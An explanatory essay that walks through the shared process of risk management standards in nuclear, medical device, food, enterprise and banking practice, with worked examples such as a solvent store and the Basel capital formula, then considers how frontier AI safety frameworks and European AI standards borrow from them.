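# Risk management standards across industries and what AI safety frameworks can borrow from them

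## The process that risk management standards share

Risk management is the work of finding out what could go wrong in an activity, judging how much it matters and deciding what to do about it. Industries whose failures can kill people or ruin economies, such as nuclear power, aviation and banking, have written standards for how to do this work. The standards differ a good deal in detail, but most describe much the same sequence of steps. The most general version is ISO 31000, a short set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In the past few years, the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have begun to publish their own risk documents. People disagree about how much those documents should take from the older standards, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing the process those standards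 describe.

### What a standard is

A standard is an agreed way of doing something. According to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, technical experts nominated by interested parties develop standards by sharing what they know and building a consensus. Laws, regulations and company policies have different origins. A legislature passes a law, which binds everyone it covers. A public agency writes a regulation under powers that a law grants, and can punish those who break it. A company sets its own policy, which binds only its staff and which it can change at any time. A standard binds nobody by itself. It gains force when a statute refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract, but even then compliance does not settle the legal question. The British edition of ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the full text of ISO 31000, warns that compliance "cannot confer immunity from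 legal obligations".

Some standards, such as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, set requirements, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. ISO 31000 gives guidelines instead, and ISO states that organisations cannot use it for certification, though they can compare their own practice with it and auditors can use it for guidance.

The text itself is being revised. ISO published the first edition in 2009, replaced it in 2018 and confirmed the second edition in 2023. ISO lists 62 national bodies as participating members of the responsible committee, which also exchanges documents with the committee that writes standards for AI. Work on a third edition began on 11 October 2024, according to *Risk management*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The committee draft, ISO's *Risk management* (2026), went out for study and ballot on 7 January 2026, and ISO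 closed the comment period on 1 March. In June ISO still listed the draft at that stage. Once the committee reaches consensus, the text becomes a draft International Standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and a final draft then needs the same level of approval (ISO, 2026). Until both votes pass, the 2018 edition remains current, and the account below follows it.

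### The steps, with a solvent store as the example

ISO 31000 has three parts: principles, a framework and a process. The principles are general advice, such as using the best available information and allowing for human behaviour and culture. The framework deals with the organisation. It holds top management accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies such as a board accountable for overseeing how management does so. Other standards largely share the process. For example, a factory manager might use it to judge whether it is safe enough to keep drums of flammable solvent in a store beside the workshop.

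Before looking for dangers, the organisation sets the scope: which activity and period to examine, what to leave out, and which decisions the results have to support. It also describes the context, meaning the surroundings in which the activity takes place. ISO includes the organisation's own workings in the context, since they can also be a source of risk. The factory manager limits the exercise to fires that start in the store, and notes that forty people work next door and that there is a school across the road, which would be missed if the scope covered only the building.

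The same opening step includes setting the risk criteria, which the organisation will later use to judge what it finds. ISO wants them in place at the start of the assessment, though it allows amendments later, because a manager who chooses the criteria after seeing the result can always choose ones that the result meets. ISO lists what the organisation has to settle, including how to measure likelihood and consequences and how to treat several risks in combination, but it supplies no numbers. The criteria should reflect "the organization's values, objectives and resources" and take account of its obligations and the views of stakeholders, ISO's word for anyone who can affect a decision, is affected by it or feels affected by it. Under ISO 31000 the organisation sets its own limit, although in some industries a regulator sets it. The factory sets its risk tolerance, the most risk it will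 accept, at one serious fire in 10,000 years, or a 1 in 10,000 chance in any one year.

The next step is risk identification, in which the organisation looks for hazards (potential sources of harm, which fall under ISO's broader term "risk sources") and the events that could follow from them, whether or not it controls the source. ISO's list of things to consider includes causes, vulnerabilities, early signs of new risks, and the investigators' own biases, assumptions and limits of knowledge. At the factory, the hazard is the solvent. The manager reads the spill records, talks to the forklift drivers and identifies a sequence in which a drum leaks, vapour spreads and something ignites it. If nobody thinks of a sequence at this stage, the organisation won't estimate its risk in the next step or add safeguards against it in later ones.

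Risk analysis then asks how likely the events are and how bad they would be. ISO defines likelihood very broadly, as the chance of something happening, whether someone has measured it or merely judged it, in numbers or in words. The factory has numbers. It expects a leak once in 200 years, and it puts the chance that a leak catches fire at 1 in 10. Multiplying the two gives the frequency of fires:

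1/200 per year × 1/10 = 1/2,000 per year, or one fire in 2,000 years.

The manager treats every such fire as serious because nothing in the store would stop it from spreading. The multiplication is sound only if 1 in 10 is the chance of ignition *given a leak*. Sparks may be rare in the store on an ordinary day, but a forklift that pierces a drum can cause both the leak and the spark, and an estimate taken from ordinary days would then be far too low. ISO asks analysts to state how confident they are and how sensitive the answer is to their inputs, and to report disagreements and assumptions to whoever makes the decision. It also says that highly uncertain events "can be difficult to quantify", which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe. For such cases, it advises only combining several techniques.

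Risk evaluation compares the result with the criteria. (AI developers use "model evaluation" differently, to mean a test of what a model can or tends to do.) One fire in 2,000 years is five times as frequent as the factory's limit of one in 10,000, so the store does not meet the criteria. ISO allows several responses to an evaluation: do nothing more, keep the existing controls, study the risk further, consider treatment, or reconsider the objectives. For the last of these, the manager could ask whether the factory needs to keep solvent at all.

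Treatment is the step where an organization makes changes in response to a risk. It overlaps with what AI developers call mitigation, which is any measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of harm. ISO's term is broader, as applying its seven options to the store shows.

| ISO's option | What it could mean at the solvent store |
|---|---|
| Avoid the risk by not starting or continuing the activity | Close the paint line and buy parts ready painted |
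| Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity | Double the stock to get a bulk discount |
| Remove the source | Switch to water-based paint |
| Change the likelihood | Install wiring that cannot spark |
| Change the consequences | Install a sprinkler |
| Share the risk | Buy fire insurance |
| Retain the risk by informed decision | Leave the store as it is, and record who accepted that |

The factory chooses the sprinkler, which it expects to control nine fires in ten before they become serious. This cuts the expected frequency of serious fires from one in 2,000 years to one in 20,000, which is half the limit. The risk that remains after mitigations are in place is called the residual risk. ISO says that decision-makers and other stakeholders should know its nature and extent, and that the organisation should document and monitor it. If the residual risk were still too high, the organisation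 would repeat the process with further treatment. ISO also warns that a treatment can create new risks. Burning solvent can float on water, so the factory must also consider where the sprinkler's water drains.

With the sprinkler in place, the store meets its limit as long as leaks happen no more often than once in 100 years. The estimate was once in 200 years, so the margin covers only a twofold error, which is small for an event this rare.

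Some activities continue throughout the process, including communication and consultation. Communication means telling people about the risk, and consultation means taking their knowledge and objections into account in the decision, including the decision about criteria. For example, the fire brigade may know how such stores burn, and the school's parents may think one fire in 10,000 years is too many. Recording and reporting also continue throughout, so that a later manager can see which figures were measured and which were guessed.

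Monitoring and review check whether the treatment works and whether the estimates still hold. If maintenance staff shut the sprinkler's valve for repairs and it stays shut for half of every year, serious fires come on average once in about 3,600 years, and the store is over its limit again although nothing in the written assessment has changed. A monthly valve test would catch this. The leak rate is much harder to check. At one leak in 200 years, the store has only about a 5% chance of a leak in any given decade, so ten years without a leak are almost no evidence that the true rate is one in 200 years rather than one in 100. Four hundred similar stores would have about two leaks a year between them, so pooling their records could show which rate is right in several years. ISO notes that people often present the process as a sequence but that it is iterative in practice. A large part of the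 reason is that the organisation has to return to steps it thought it had finished when it gets new evidence.

### Two definitions of risk

The example treats risk as the chance of a fire, but ISO 31000 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, whether positive, negative or both. Safety bodies use this wording too. ERA's *Risk*, a definition page of the European Union Agency for Railways, repeats both the definition and its notes.

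The rival definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission wrote for people who draft safety standards. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, also uses it. It defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, where harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The definition doesn't specify how to combine the two. If an assessor measures severity in deaths and multiplies it by probability, an accident that kills one person every 2,000 years carries the same risk as one that kills a thousand people every two million years. An assessor who thinks the second is worse has to combine the two quantities in some other way.

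The two standards treat fire insurance differently. ISO 31000 counts it as a risk treatment, because a fire does less damage to the company's objectives if an insurer pays for the building. Under Guide 51, the same policy leaves the risk of injury unchanged, because it doesn't prevent anyone from being burned. ISO 31000 also counts the saving from the bulk discount as part of the risk, and lets the company increase the danger to get it. Guide 51 leaves the saving out of the risk, so anyone who wants to argue that a benefit justifies a harm has to do so separately, as makers of medical devices do when they weigh a treatment's side effects against its value to patients.

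The ISO 31000 definition is useful to a board of directors, which has to compare fires with lawsuits and lost sales, and also consider what it hopes to gain. ISO asks organisations to look beyond economic considerations when they justify a treatment, and to take account of all their obligations and the views of stakeholders. But the children across the road count only through the company's objectives and duties, or if someone consults their parents. Guide 51 counts their injuries from the start. Its definition is better when the organisation taking the risk gets most of the gain and strangers bear much of the harm, because a large expected profit cannot make the harm look smaller.

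### How far the standards agree

The claim that standards share a process has support beyond ISO's own text. Raz and Hillson's *A Comparative Review of Risk Management Standards* (2005) compared nine major standards by scope, process steps and emphasis. It discussed their common ground and differences, and pointed out how they complement one another.

In a briefing for the Canadian government, *Information Brief on International Risk Management Standards*, Saner (2005) compared Canada's 1997 national standard with ISO's 2002 vocabulary and found that they gave the basic elements the same names, except that the Canadian standard used "risk control" where ISO used "risk treatment". Other bodies, including the World Health Organization and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, used "risk management" in a narrower sense that goes back to a 1983 framework from the United States National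 Research Council. This sense excludes the analysis of risk and communication about it, which those bodies place under other headings.

| Part of the work | Canada (1997) and ISO (2002) | The narrower usage |
|---|---|---|
| The whole undertaking | Risk management | Risk analysis |
| The scientific work | Risk analysis | Risk assessment |
| The main decision | Risk evaluation | Risk management |
| Handling a risk once accepted | Risk control or risk treatment | Risk management |

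A food safety official who asks for a "risk analysis" may therefore want the whole process but get only one step of it from a colleague trained on ISO's terms. Saner wrote that he did not know of "a single debate that is more hampered by semantic confusion". To avoid this, he used neutral words to divide the process into five activities: set goals and focus, describe, prescribe, communicate, and monitor and learn. ISO 31000, first published four years later, fits them easily.

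The frameworks do differ in emphasis. The International Risk Governance Council, a Swiss-based body founded in 2004, gave as much weight to a risk's social setting, including who the actors are and how differently they see the danger, as to its assessment. Saner saw no fundamental disagreement between the council's framework and the Canadian standard, but noted that the Canadian one did not emphasise social setting.

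The standards' agreement is good evidence that the sequence is usable across very different kinds of work. It is weaker evidence that the sequence prevents accidents, because the standards did not arise independently, and committees that read each other's documents tend to agree whether or not they are right. Australia and New Zealand issued the first national standard in 1995, ISO based its 2009 edition on a later version of that text, and a Canadian working group contributed to ISO's draft. The sequence is also general enough that two organisations can follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions, a common complaint about ISO 31000.

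### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for finding, assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. A few developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had written such policies by the end of 2023, and the practice spread after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. At the summit, 16 companies from several countries signed the voluntary commitments published by the UK government as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and others had joined them by February 2025. The signatories promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France, according to the text in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*. The promised contents closely follow the older risk management process, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*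 summarised them. The companies would set thresholds at which severe risks become unacceptable, which are equivalent to risk criteria. They would also assess their models' risks at every stage of the AI lifecycle and explain how they would choose and apply mitigations to stay within the thresholds. The companies went further than ISO 31000 by saying that they would not develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. Under ISO 31000, when no treatment reduces a risk enough, the organisation is asked to record the risk and keep it under review, and giving up the activity is only one of seven options listed. Each company sets the thresholds that determine what counts as sufficient mitigation in its own framework.

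## How the standards of different industries differ

The factory manager with the solvent store made several choices that the risk management process leaves open. The manager assessed a site, counted injuries to neighbours as well as staff, and set the company's own numerical limit on risk. The manager did not weigh the paint line's profits against the risk, and no outside body certified the result. Standards in other industries reflect different choices, and anyone who borrows a method from one of them also adopts the choices built into it.

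Risk management frameworks written for particular industries differ in substance, as those for medical devices, food and finance show. Basabe, in *Comparing and Contrasting Approaches to Risk Governance*, concluded that frameworks from ISO, United Nations bodies, the OECD and two national governments differed mainly in their origins, terminology and audience, but that comparison left out industry-specific frameworks.

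### Medical devices

ISO 14971, *Medical devices* (2019), applies to equipment, laboratory tests and software from first design to disposal. ISO confirmed this edition as current in March 2025. It covers harm to users and other people as well as to patients. It does not cover business risk or the decision to use a device on a particular patient, which belongs to the doctor and the patient.

The analysis follows a chain from hazard to hazardous situation to harm. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. In an electric hospital bed, the hazard is the mains voltage. If a cable wears through where a nurse can touch it, that is a hazardous situation, and the harm is an electric shock. The convener of the group responsible for the standard, van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, splits the probability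 of harm in the same way:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. If one bed in 10,000 has a bare wire in a given year, and one bare wire in 50 shocks somebody, the manufacturer should expect one shock a year for every 500,000 beds. The split is optional, but it shows which probability a remedy would lower. A tougher cable lowers P1, and a switch that cuts the current when it leaks lowers P2.

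One hazardous situation can lead to several kinds of harm, and van Vroonhoven wants manufacturers to assess each as a separate risk. For example, a mild burn may be so much more common than a fatal shock that it is the larger risk. Manufacturers also have to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use they did not intend but could readily predict from how people behave. Such misuse can be deliberate. Sabotage usually falls outside the analysis because nobody can foresee it, but van Vroonhoven makes an exception for hackers because manufacturers can reasonably expect their attacks.

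The standard requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. Top management writes a policy for setting the criteria, and the policy must take account of regulations, other standards, the current state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders. Manufacturers record the criteria for each device in its risk management plan before the assessment starts. Many companies use a chart of severity against probability. Van Vroonhoven accepts the chart as an aid but warns that it cannot replace the criteria, because a relevant regulation or technical standard may already specify what a safe design requires.

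Under ISO 14971, the medical device standard, a manufacturer must consider remedies in a fixed order if a risk is too high. The first is safe design, such as a casing that keeps fingers away from live parts or a single-use syringe that cannot be used twice. If design cannot remove the risk, the manufacturer adds protection, such as a lead screen or an alarm, and only then turns to warnings, instructions and training. This order makes sense because a safe design doesn't depend on the user reading and following a warning. ISO 31000, by contrast, lists seven treatment options without ranking them.

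If a risk still fails the criteria and the manufacturer can find no practicable way to reduce it further, the manufacturer may carry out a benefit-risk analysis, which uses data and medical literature to judge whether the device's benefits outweigh that risk. ISO defines benefit as a good effect on a person's health, the management of patients or public health, so the company's profit does not count. An implant that causes a stroke in one patient in 100 might pass if it keeps people with failing hearts alive, but would surely fail if it only smoothed wrinkles. If the benefits are too small, the manufacturer can change the device or narrow its intended use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients, but has to abandon the device if neither works.

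The manufacturer must also judge the device's overall residual risk against its benefits, because small risks add up. A device with 200 independent faults, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring a patient in a year, has a total risk of about 1 in 500. The criteria for overall risk can differ from those for single risks. The manufacturer must tell users about any significant remaining risks and, once the device is on sale, actively look for evidence that its estimates were wrong rather than wait for complaints.

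### Food

Food producers use a system with the awkward name of Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point, or HACCP. The international text is Codex Alimentarius' *General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2022). Codex is the food standards programme of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization. The text starts with ordinary hygiene, such as clean water and clean hands, which is sufficient for some businesses. HACCP deals with the significant hazards that hygiene alone does not control. It has seven principles, which a dairy could apply as follows:

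1. **Analyse the hazards and identify control measures.** Raw milk can carry *Salmonella* and *Listeria*, and heat kills both.
2. **Determine the critical control points.** These are the steps where control is essential. The dairy chooses the pasteuriser, because no later step would kill the bacteria.
3. **Set validated critical limits.** A critical limit separates acceptable food from unacceptable food. The dairy's limits are at least 72°C for at least 15 seconds, which laboratory studies support.
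4. **Monitor each control point.** A sensor records the temperature continuously, and the flow rate shows how long the milk stays hot.
5. **Decide on corrective actions in advance.** If the temperature drops to 71°C, a valve sends the milk back for reheating and staff look for the cause.
6. **Validate the plan, then verify that it works.** Before production starts, the dairy gathers evidence that the whole plan can control the hazards. Later, someone other than the pasteuriser's operator calibrates the sensor and checks the records.
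7. **Keep documents and records.** An inspector can then see both the reasons for the limits and whether the dairy kept to them.

The critical limit applies to the process, so nobody at the dairy has to estimate how many people its milk will make ill. Scientists have already worked out how much heat kills the bacteria, and the operator needs only a thermometer. Milk heated to only 71°C breaches the limit whether or not anyone would have fallen ill from it, and Codex Alimentarius treats a breach as a sign that the dairy has probably produced unsafe food.

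Monitoring food during production works better than testing the finished product. If one carton in 1,000 carries bacteria, a dairy that tests 60 cartons has about a 6% chance of finding a bad one, and would have to test about 3,000 for a 95% chance. For monitoring, Codex prefers physical and chemical measurements to bacterial tests because they are faster, so staff can isolate suspect food before it leaves the building.

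HACCP has no equivalent of benefit-risk analysis. Codex defines an acceptable level of a hazard as one at or below which the food is considered safe for its intended use, and businesses take these levels from regulation and scientific evidence. If no step has a control measure for a significant hazard, the business should change the product or the process. Public authorities oversee the system, and private bodies such as TÜV NORD certify businesses against the Codex text.

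The method works only if someone has already identified the hazard and found a variable that staff can measure or observe in time to act. Bacteria in milk meet both conditions, but a new contaminant with no known safe level does not.

### Finance and enterprise risk

Outside safety work, many organisations manage risk with a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a body funded by five American accounting, finance and audit associations. *Standards*, a guide from UNC Charlotte, describes COSO's framework and ISO 31000 as the two most widely used standards for managing risk across a whole enterprise.

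COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) has twenty principles in five components: governance and culture; strategy and objective-setting; performance; review and revision; and information, communication and reporting. The familiar steps of identifying, assessing and responding to risks are mostly in the third component. Much of the rest is about how a board and its managers choose a strategy. COSO argues that the largest losses of value come from strategies that don't fit the organisation's mission or whose implications its leaders have not thought through. Such strategies can harm an organisation even when it manages the risks to them well.

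COSO judges risk against an organisation's "risk appetite", the amount of risk it is willing to take in pursuit of value. Management proposes the appetite, and the board reviews and challenges it. Like ISO 31000, COSO counts the upside of risk as well as the downside. It also has the organisation judge its risks as a portfolio. Bosetti explains in *Risk Management Standards in Global Markets* that under COSO's earlier edition, a company could accept high risk in one unit if low risk in another offset it, provided the total stayed within its appetite. Under ISO 14971, a company cannot offset the risk of a dangerous pump with the safety of its thermometers.

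Practitioners disagree about how different COSO and ISO 31000 are. In *Revised ISO 31000 Risk Management Standard*, Tophoff complained that ISO's 2018 edition still centred on a stand-alone process, while COSO had made risk part of running the organisation. UNC Charlotte's guide credits both standards with that change. Tophoff's complaint seems overstated, since ISO 31000 also holds top management accountable, but COSO gives far more detail about strategy. Tophoff recommended that organisations read both and combine whatever suits them.

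Neither framework gives much detail on who should check the people taking the risks. Many organisations use the "three lines" model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) for this. In a bank, the staff who make loans and manage the risks of lending have first-line roles. Specialists who advise them, monitor the lending and challenge their estimates have second-line roles. Internal auditors, the third line, examine the work of both and answer to the board, which also sets the bank's risk appetite.

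According to the IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, the institute revised the model in 2020 and dropped "defence" from its name, partly because internal auditors also give advice. Some critics had said that "lines" suggested barriers between departments, so the new version describes roles and allows one team to have both first-line and second-line roles.

There is less agreement on how independent the second line can be. The IIA holds that it is never fully independent of management, even if its head reports directly to the board, because it takes part in management's decisions. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the main committee of bank supervisors, counts risk management and compliance among the control functions with "a responsibility independent from management". A chief risk officer can be independent of the lending desk in that the desk cannot give the officer orders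 or cut the officer's bonus. But an officer who helped set the lending limits is a poor judge of whether they were right. Auditors face the same problem, so the IIA tells them to leave assurance on work they recently ran to a qualified outsider.

### Bank capital

Banks also have to meet a numerical standard that they do not choose. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors and central banks, writes international rules on how much capital a bank should hold, and national authorities turn them into law. Capital is money, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Under the internal ratings-based approach, a bank can use its own estimates of its loans' risk if its supervisor approves, but the committee supplies the formula that turns those estimates into a capital requirement.

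The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) begins with the losses a bank should expect in an average year:

expected loss = probability of default × exposure at default × loss given default

Take a one-year loan of €1 million to a large company. If the company has a 1% chance of defaulting, and the bank would lose 45% of the money if it did, the expected loss is €4,500. Banks treat this as a cost of doing business and cover it through interest charges and provisions. Capital is for the unexpected loss, meaning the amount by which losses in a bad year exceed the average. Per euro lent for one year, the requirement is:

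K = LGD × N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)] − PD × LGD

PD is the probability of default, and LGD is the loss given default, which the bank must estimate for a downturn. N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes depend on the same economy, and the committee's formula sets it at about 0.19 for this loan. The long term in square brackets raises the chance of default from the ordinary 1% to about 14%, the chance in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse. The loss in such a year would average about €63,100. The bank subtracts the expected loss of €4,500 and must hold the remaining €58,600 or so as capital against the loan.

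Most of that sum depends on the assumption that borrowers get into trouble together. If defaults were independent, a bank with 1,000 such loans would see more than about 2% of them default only once in a thousand years. The Basel Committee's current text, *IRB approach*, multiplies the correlation parameter, R, by 1.25 for loans to very large or unregulated financial institutions, so banks need more capital for those loans.

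The 99.9% confidence level means that a bank's losses should exceed its capital on average once in a thousand years. The Basel Committee wrote that it chose such a high level partly to allow for errors in the banks' estimates and in the model, and partly because some of the capital absorbs losses less well than the rest. The true failure rate could therefore be well above one in a thousand, and the confidence level is not necessarily the failure rate that society has agreed to accept. Failures would also cluster in time. The model links all borrowers to a single economic factor, so if every bank held exactly the minimum, the same very bad year would exhaust the capital of all of them.

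The formula also sets the capital for each loan regardless of the bank's other loans. The committee wanted this because anything else would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. It set the formula to suit well-diversified banks, and expects supervisors to deal separately with a bank that isn't, such as one with half its money in offices in a single city.

National authorities adopt the Basel rules at different times and in different forms. American regulators withdrew a 2023 plan and issued three new proposals in March 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December that the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its version.

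### Where the differences come from

The table adds four other traditions. One is UK regulation of major hazards, which covers sites such as refineries and large chemical stores. It requires operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth.

| Standard or field | What it assesses | Whose loss counts | Who sets the criteria | Numbers or judgement | Can benefits offset risk? | Certification |
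|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Any organisation or activity | The organisation's; other people's through its objectives and duties | The organisation | Either | Yes | None |
| COSO | A whole organisation and its strategy | The organisation's and its stakeholders' | Management and the board | Either | Yes | None |
| ISO 14971 | A medical device | Patients, users, other people, property and the environment | The manufacturer, within regulations | Either | Yes, but only health benefits | Regulators or their appointed bodies review many devices before sale |
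| HACCP | A food production process | Consumers | Authorities and the business, from scientific evidence | Measurable or observable limits | No | Available from private bodies |
| Basel | A bank's loans and other exposures | The bank's creditors | The Basel Committee and national authorities | Numbers | Income can cover expected losses only | None; supervisors approve internal models |
| Aviation | An aircraft design and its systems | People on board and on the ground | The regulator | Both | No | The regulator certifies the design |
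| Nuclear power | A plant on its site | The public and workers | The regulator | Both | Governments weigh benefits separately | The regulator licenses the plant |
| UK major hazards | An industrial site | Workers, neighbours and the environment | The regulator sets outer limits; the operator applies ALARP | Both | The cost of further cuts counts | None; the regulator examines a safety report from the most hazardous sites |
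| Information security (ISO/IEC 27001) | An organisation's handling of information | The organisation's, including its duties to others | The organisation | Either | Yes | Available from outside auditors |

Much of the difference between standards comes from the kind of harm each industry faces. A bank can prepare for bad loans by holding a buffer of money, which doesn't make any borrower less likely to default but lets the bank survive when many do. Money can't restore a patient's life, so the medical device standard ISO 14971 puts safe design first. Different financial losses are also easy to add up, which makes it natural for banks to assess risk across a whole portfolio, an approach that would be strange in medicine.

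Industries also differ in how much data they have. Banks see loans default every year, and a laboratory can repeat a heating test as often as it likes. A new medical device has no record of its own, so its maker has to combine evidence from similar devices with judgement. Crashes and reactor accidents are too rare for past counts to give a reliable rate, so engineers estimate their likelihood from the failure rates of parts. Even banks have much less data on the one-in-a-thousand year that sets their capital requirement than on ordinary years, so they depend on a model for it.

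The choice of risk criteria and the treatment of benefits depend partly on who bears the loss and who gains. When a company mainly risks its owners' money, its board can reasonably decide how much to risk. A bank's shareholders gain when it holds less capital, but creditors bear part of the loss if it fails, so supervisors set the level. Patients bear the risk of a medical device but also get its benefit, so the two can be weighed for the same person. People who buy milk get no benefit from *Salmonella* to weigh against the risk, and they can get the same benefit from milk that has been properly heated.

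ISO 14971 fits this explanation less well, because the manufacturer sets the criteria even though patients bear the harm. Part of the reason is that the standard covers everything from thermometers to heart implants, and no single limit would suit them all. The manufacturer also has less freedom than the standard alone suggests, since regulators can impose their own requirements and a doctor or patient can refuse the device.

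An auditor can check a dairy's temperature records against its limits, but COSO and ISO 31000 offer only advice, which leaves an auditor little to certify. Certificates also differ in what they cover. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate means that a company has a working system for managing information security, though the company can still have accepted a large risk of a break-in. An aircraft's type certificate is a regulator's finding that the design itself meets the safety requirements.

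## The case for applying the general process to AI

The Basel capital formula relies on assumptions about loans, and pasteurisation temperatures are chosen to kill bacteria, so neither transfers directly to AI. The sequence of steps that the standards share assumes much less about the activity. Standards bodies therefore hold that developers of frontier AI should adopt that sequence, compare their own frameworks with it and fill the gaps. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, supports this view and compares five companies' frameworks with the standards step by step.

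### Why the process might transfer

ISO (2018) presents ISO 31000 as a common approach to any type of risk, and that claim is plausible. Even without accident statistics, a company can name the harms it worries about, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and record who made the decision. The process also guards against mistakes that have little to do with any particular technology. For example, a solvent manufacturer and a language model developer will both miss unfamiliar hazards if they look only for familiar ones.

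A shared process also helps outsiders compare companies. If one developer calls a model's risk "high" and another calls a similar model's risk "moderate", a regulator can't tell whether the models differ or the developers are just using different words. *Standards and Accreditation* (International Accreditation Forum, 2021) argues that risk management benefits from the rigour of the terms agreed for ISO 31000.

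The more careful proponents of this view don't think the standards are enough by themselves. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the standards are often abstract, predate general-purpose AI, and change too slowly, since ISO reviews its standards only every five years. They want to fit the methods AI companies have developed into the established structure. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar combination in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* because they thought the companies' approaches often lacked the systematic rigour of other high-risk industries.

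### Versions written for AI

Several bodies have already adapted the process, or parts of it, to AI.

| Document | What it is | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing risk from AI | First edition dates from 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for an AI management system, which outside auditors can certify | First edition dates from 2023 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance from a US agency | Version 1.0 dates from 2023; a revision is in progress |
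| prEN 18228 | European requirements for AI risk management | Draft; publication due in March 2027 |
| EN 18286 | European requirements for quality management in AI | In use since October 2026 |

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000 to AI. It keeps the same steps and adds advice on what to look for, including sources of risk such as poor training data. As Ziosi and colleagues note, its advice also includes reviewing public information about comparable systems on the market. A company about to release a tutoring chatbot, for example, should find out how earlier ones failed.

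ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs its AI work as a whole, and risk management is only one component. As with ISO/IEC 27001, a certificate covers the management system, not the safety of any particular model.

The American counterpart is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, published in 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping roughly matches ISO's context and risk identification steps, and measuring matches its analysis step. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. A company that took its list of possible harms from the revised text could overlook misinformation, which is a good reason to treat any such list as a starting point.

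The European drafts have more legal weight. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and relies on standards from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC for much of the technical detail. The draft on risk management, prEN 18228 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026), resembles the medical device standard, ISO 14971, more than ISO 31000. Like ISO 14971, it defines risk in terms of harm, leaves out risks to the business, and requires objective criteria for acceptable risk, a hierarchy of remedies and a separate judgement of overall residual risk. ISO 31000 appears in an informative annex to the draft.

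The draft also goes beyond the medical device standard. It covers interference with fundamental rights as well as harm to health and safety, so a recruitment system that unfairly rejects women poses a risk even if nobody is injured. Its definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems. Like ISO 14971, it sets no acceptable level of risk. Providers are expected to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which need not include experimental research. That could set a low bar for frontier AI, where many methods of controlling models are still experimental.

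The drafting committee finalised the text in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026). The public enquiry, in which national bodies collect comments, opened on 7 May 2026. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* lists publication for 30 March 2027. Germany's enquiry on DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) ran from 11 September to 11 November.

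The companion standard on quality management is further along. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard published in support of the Act. It became applicable on 14 October, when the EU cited it in its Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this citation gives a standard "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

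These European standards concern AI systems with an intended purpose. The EU has a separate code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, and it also draws on the older process. The code requires signatories to set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and to explain how the thresholds guide their decisions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). They must also assign responsibility for risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, four roles that closely resemble those of a bank's board and its three lines. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) traces the code's rules on responsibility to good practice in other safety-critical industries.

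### Five companies' frameworks against the standards

Ziosi and colleagues compared the standards with five of the longest-established frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. They worked from published documents and acknowledge that companies may do more internally than they disclose. The comparison also dates quickly. It cites version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, but the Future of Life Institute lists a version 3.0 from 22 September 2025, shortly before the memo came out.

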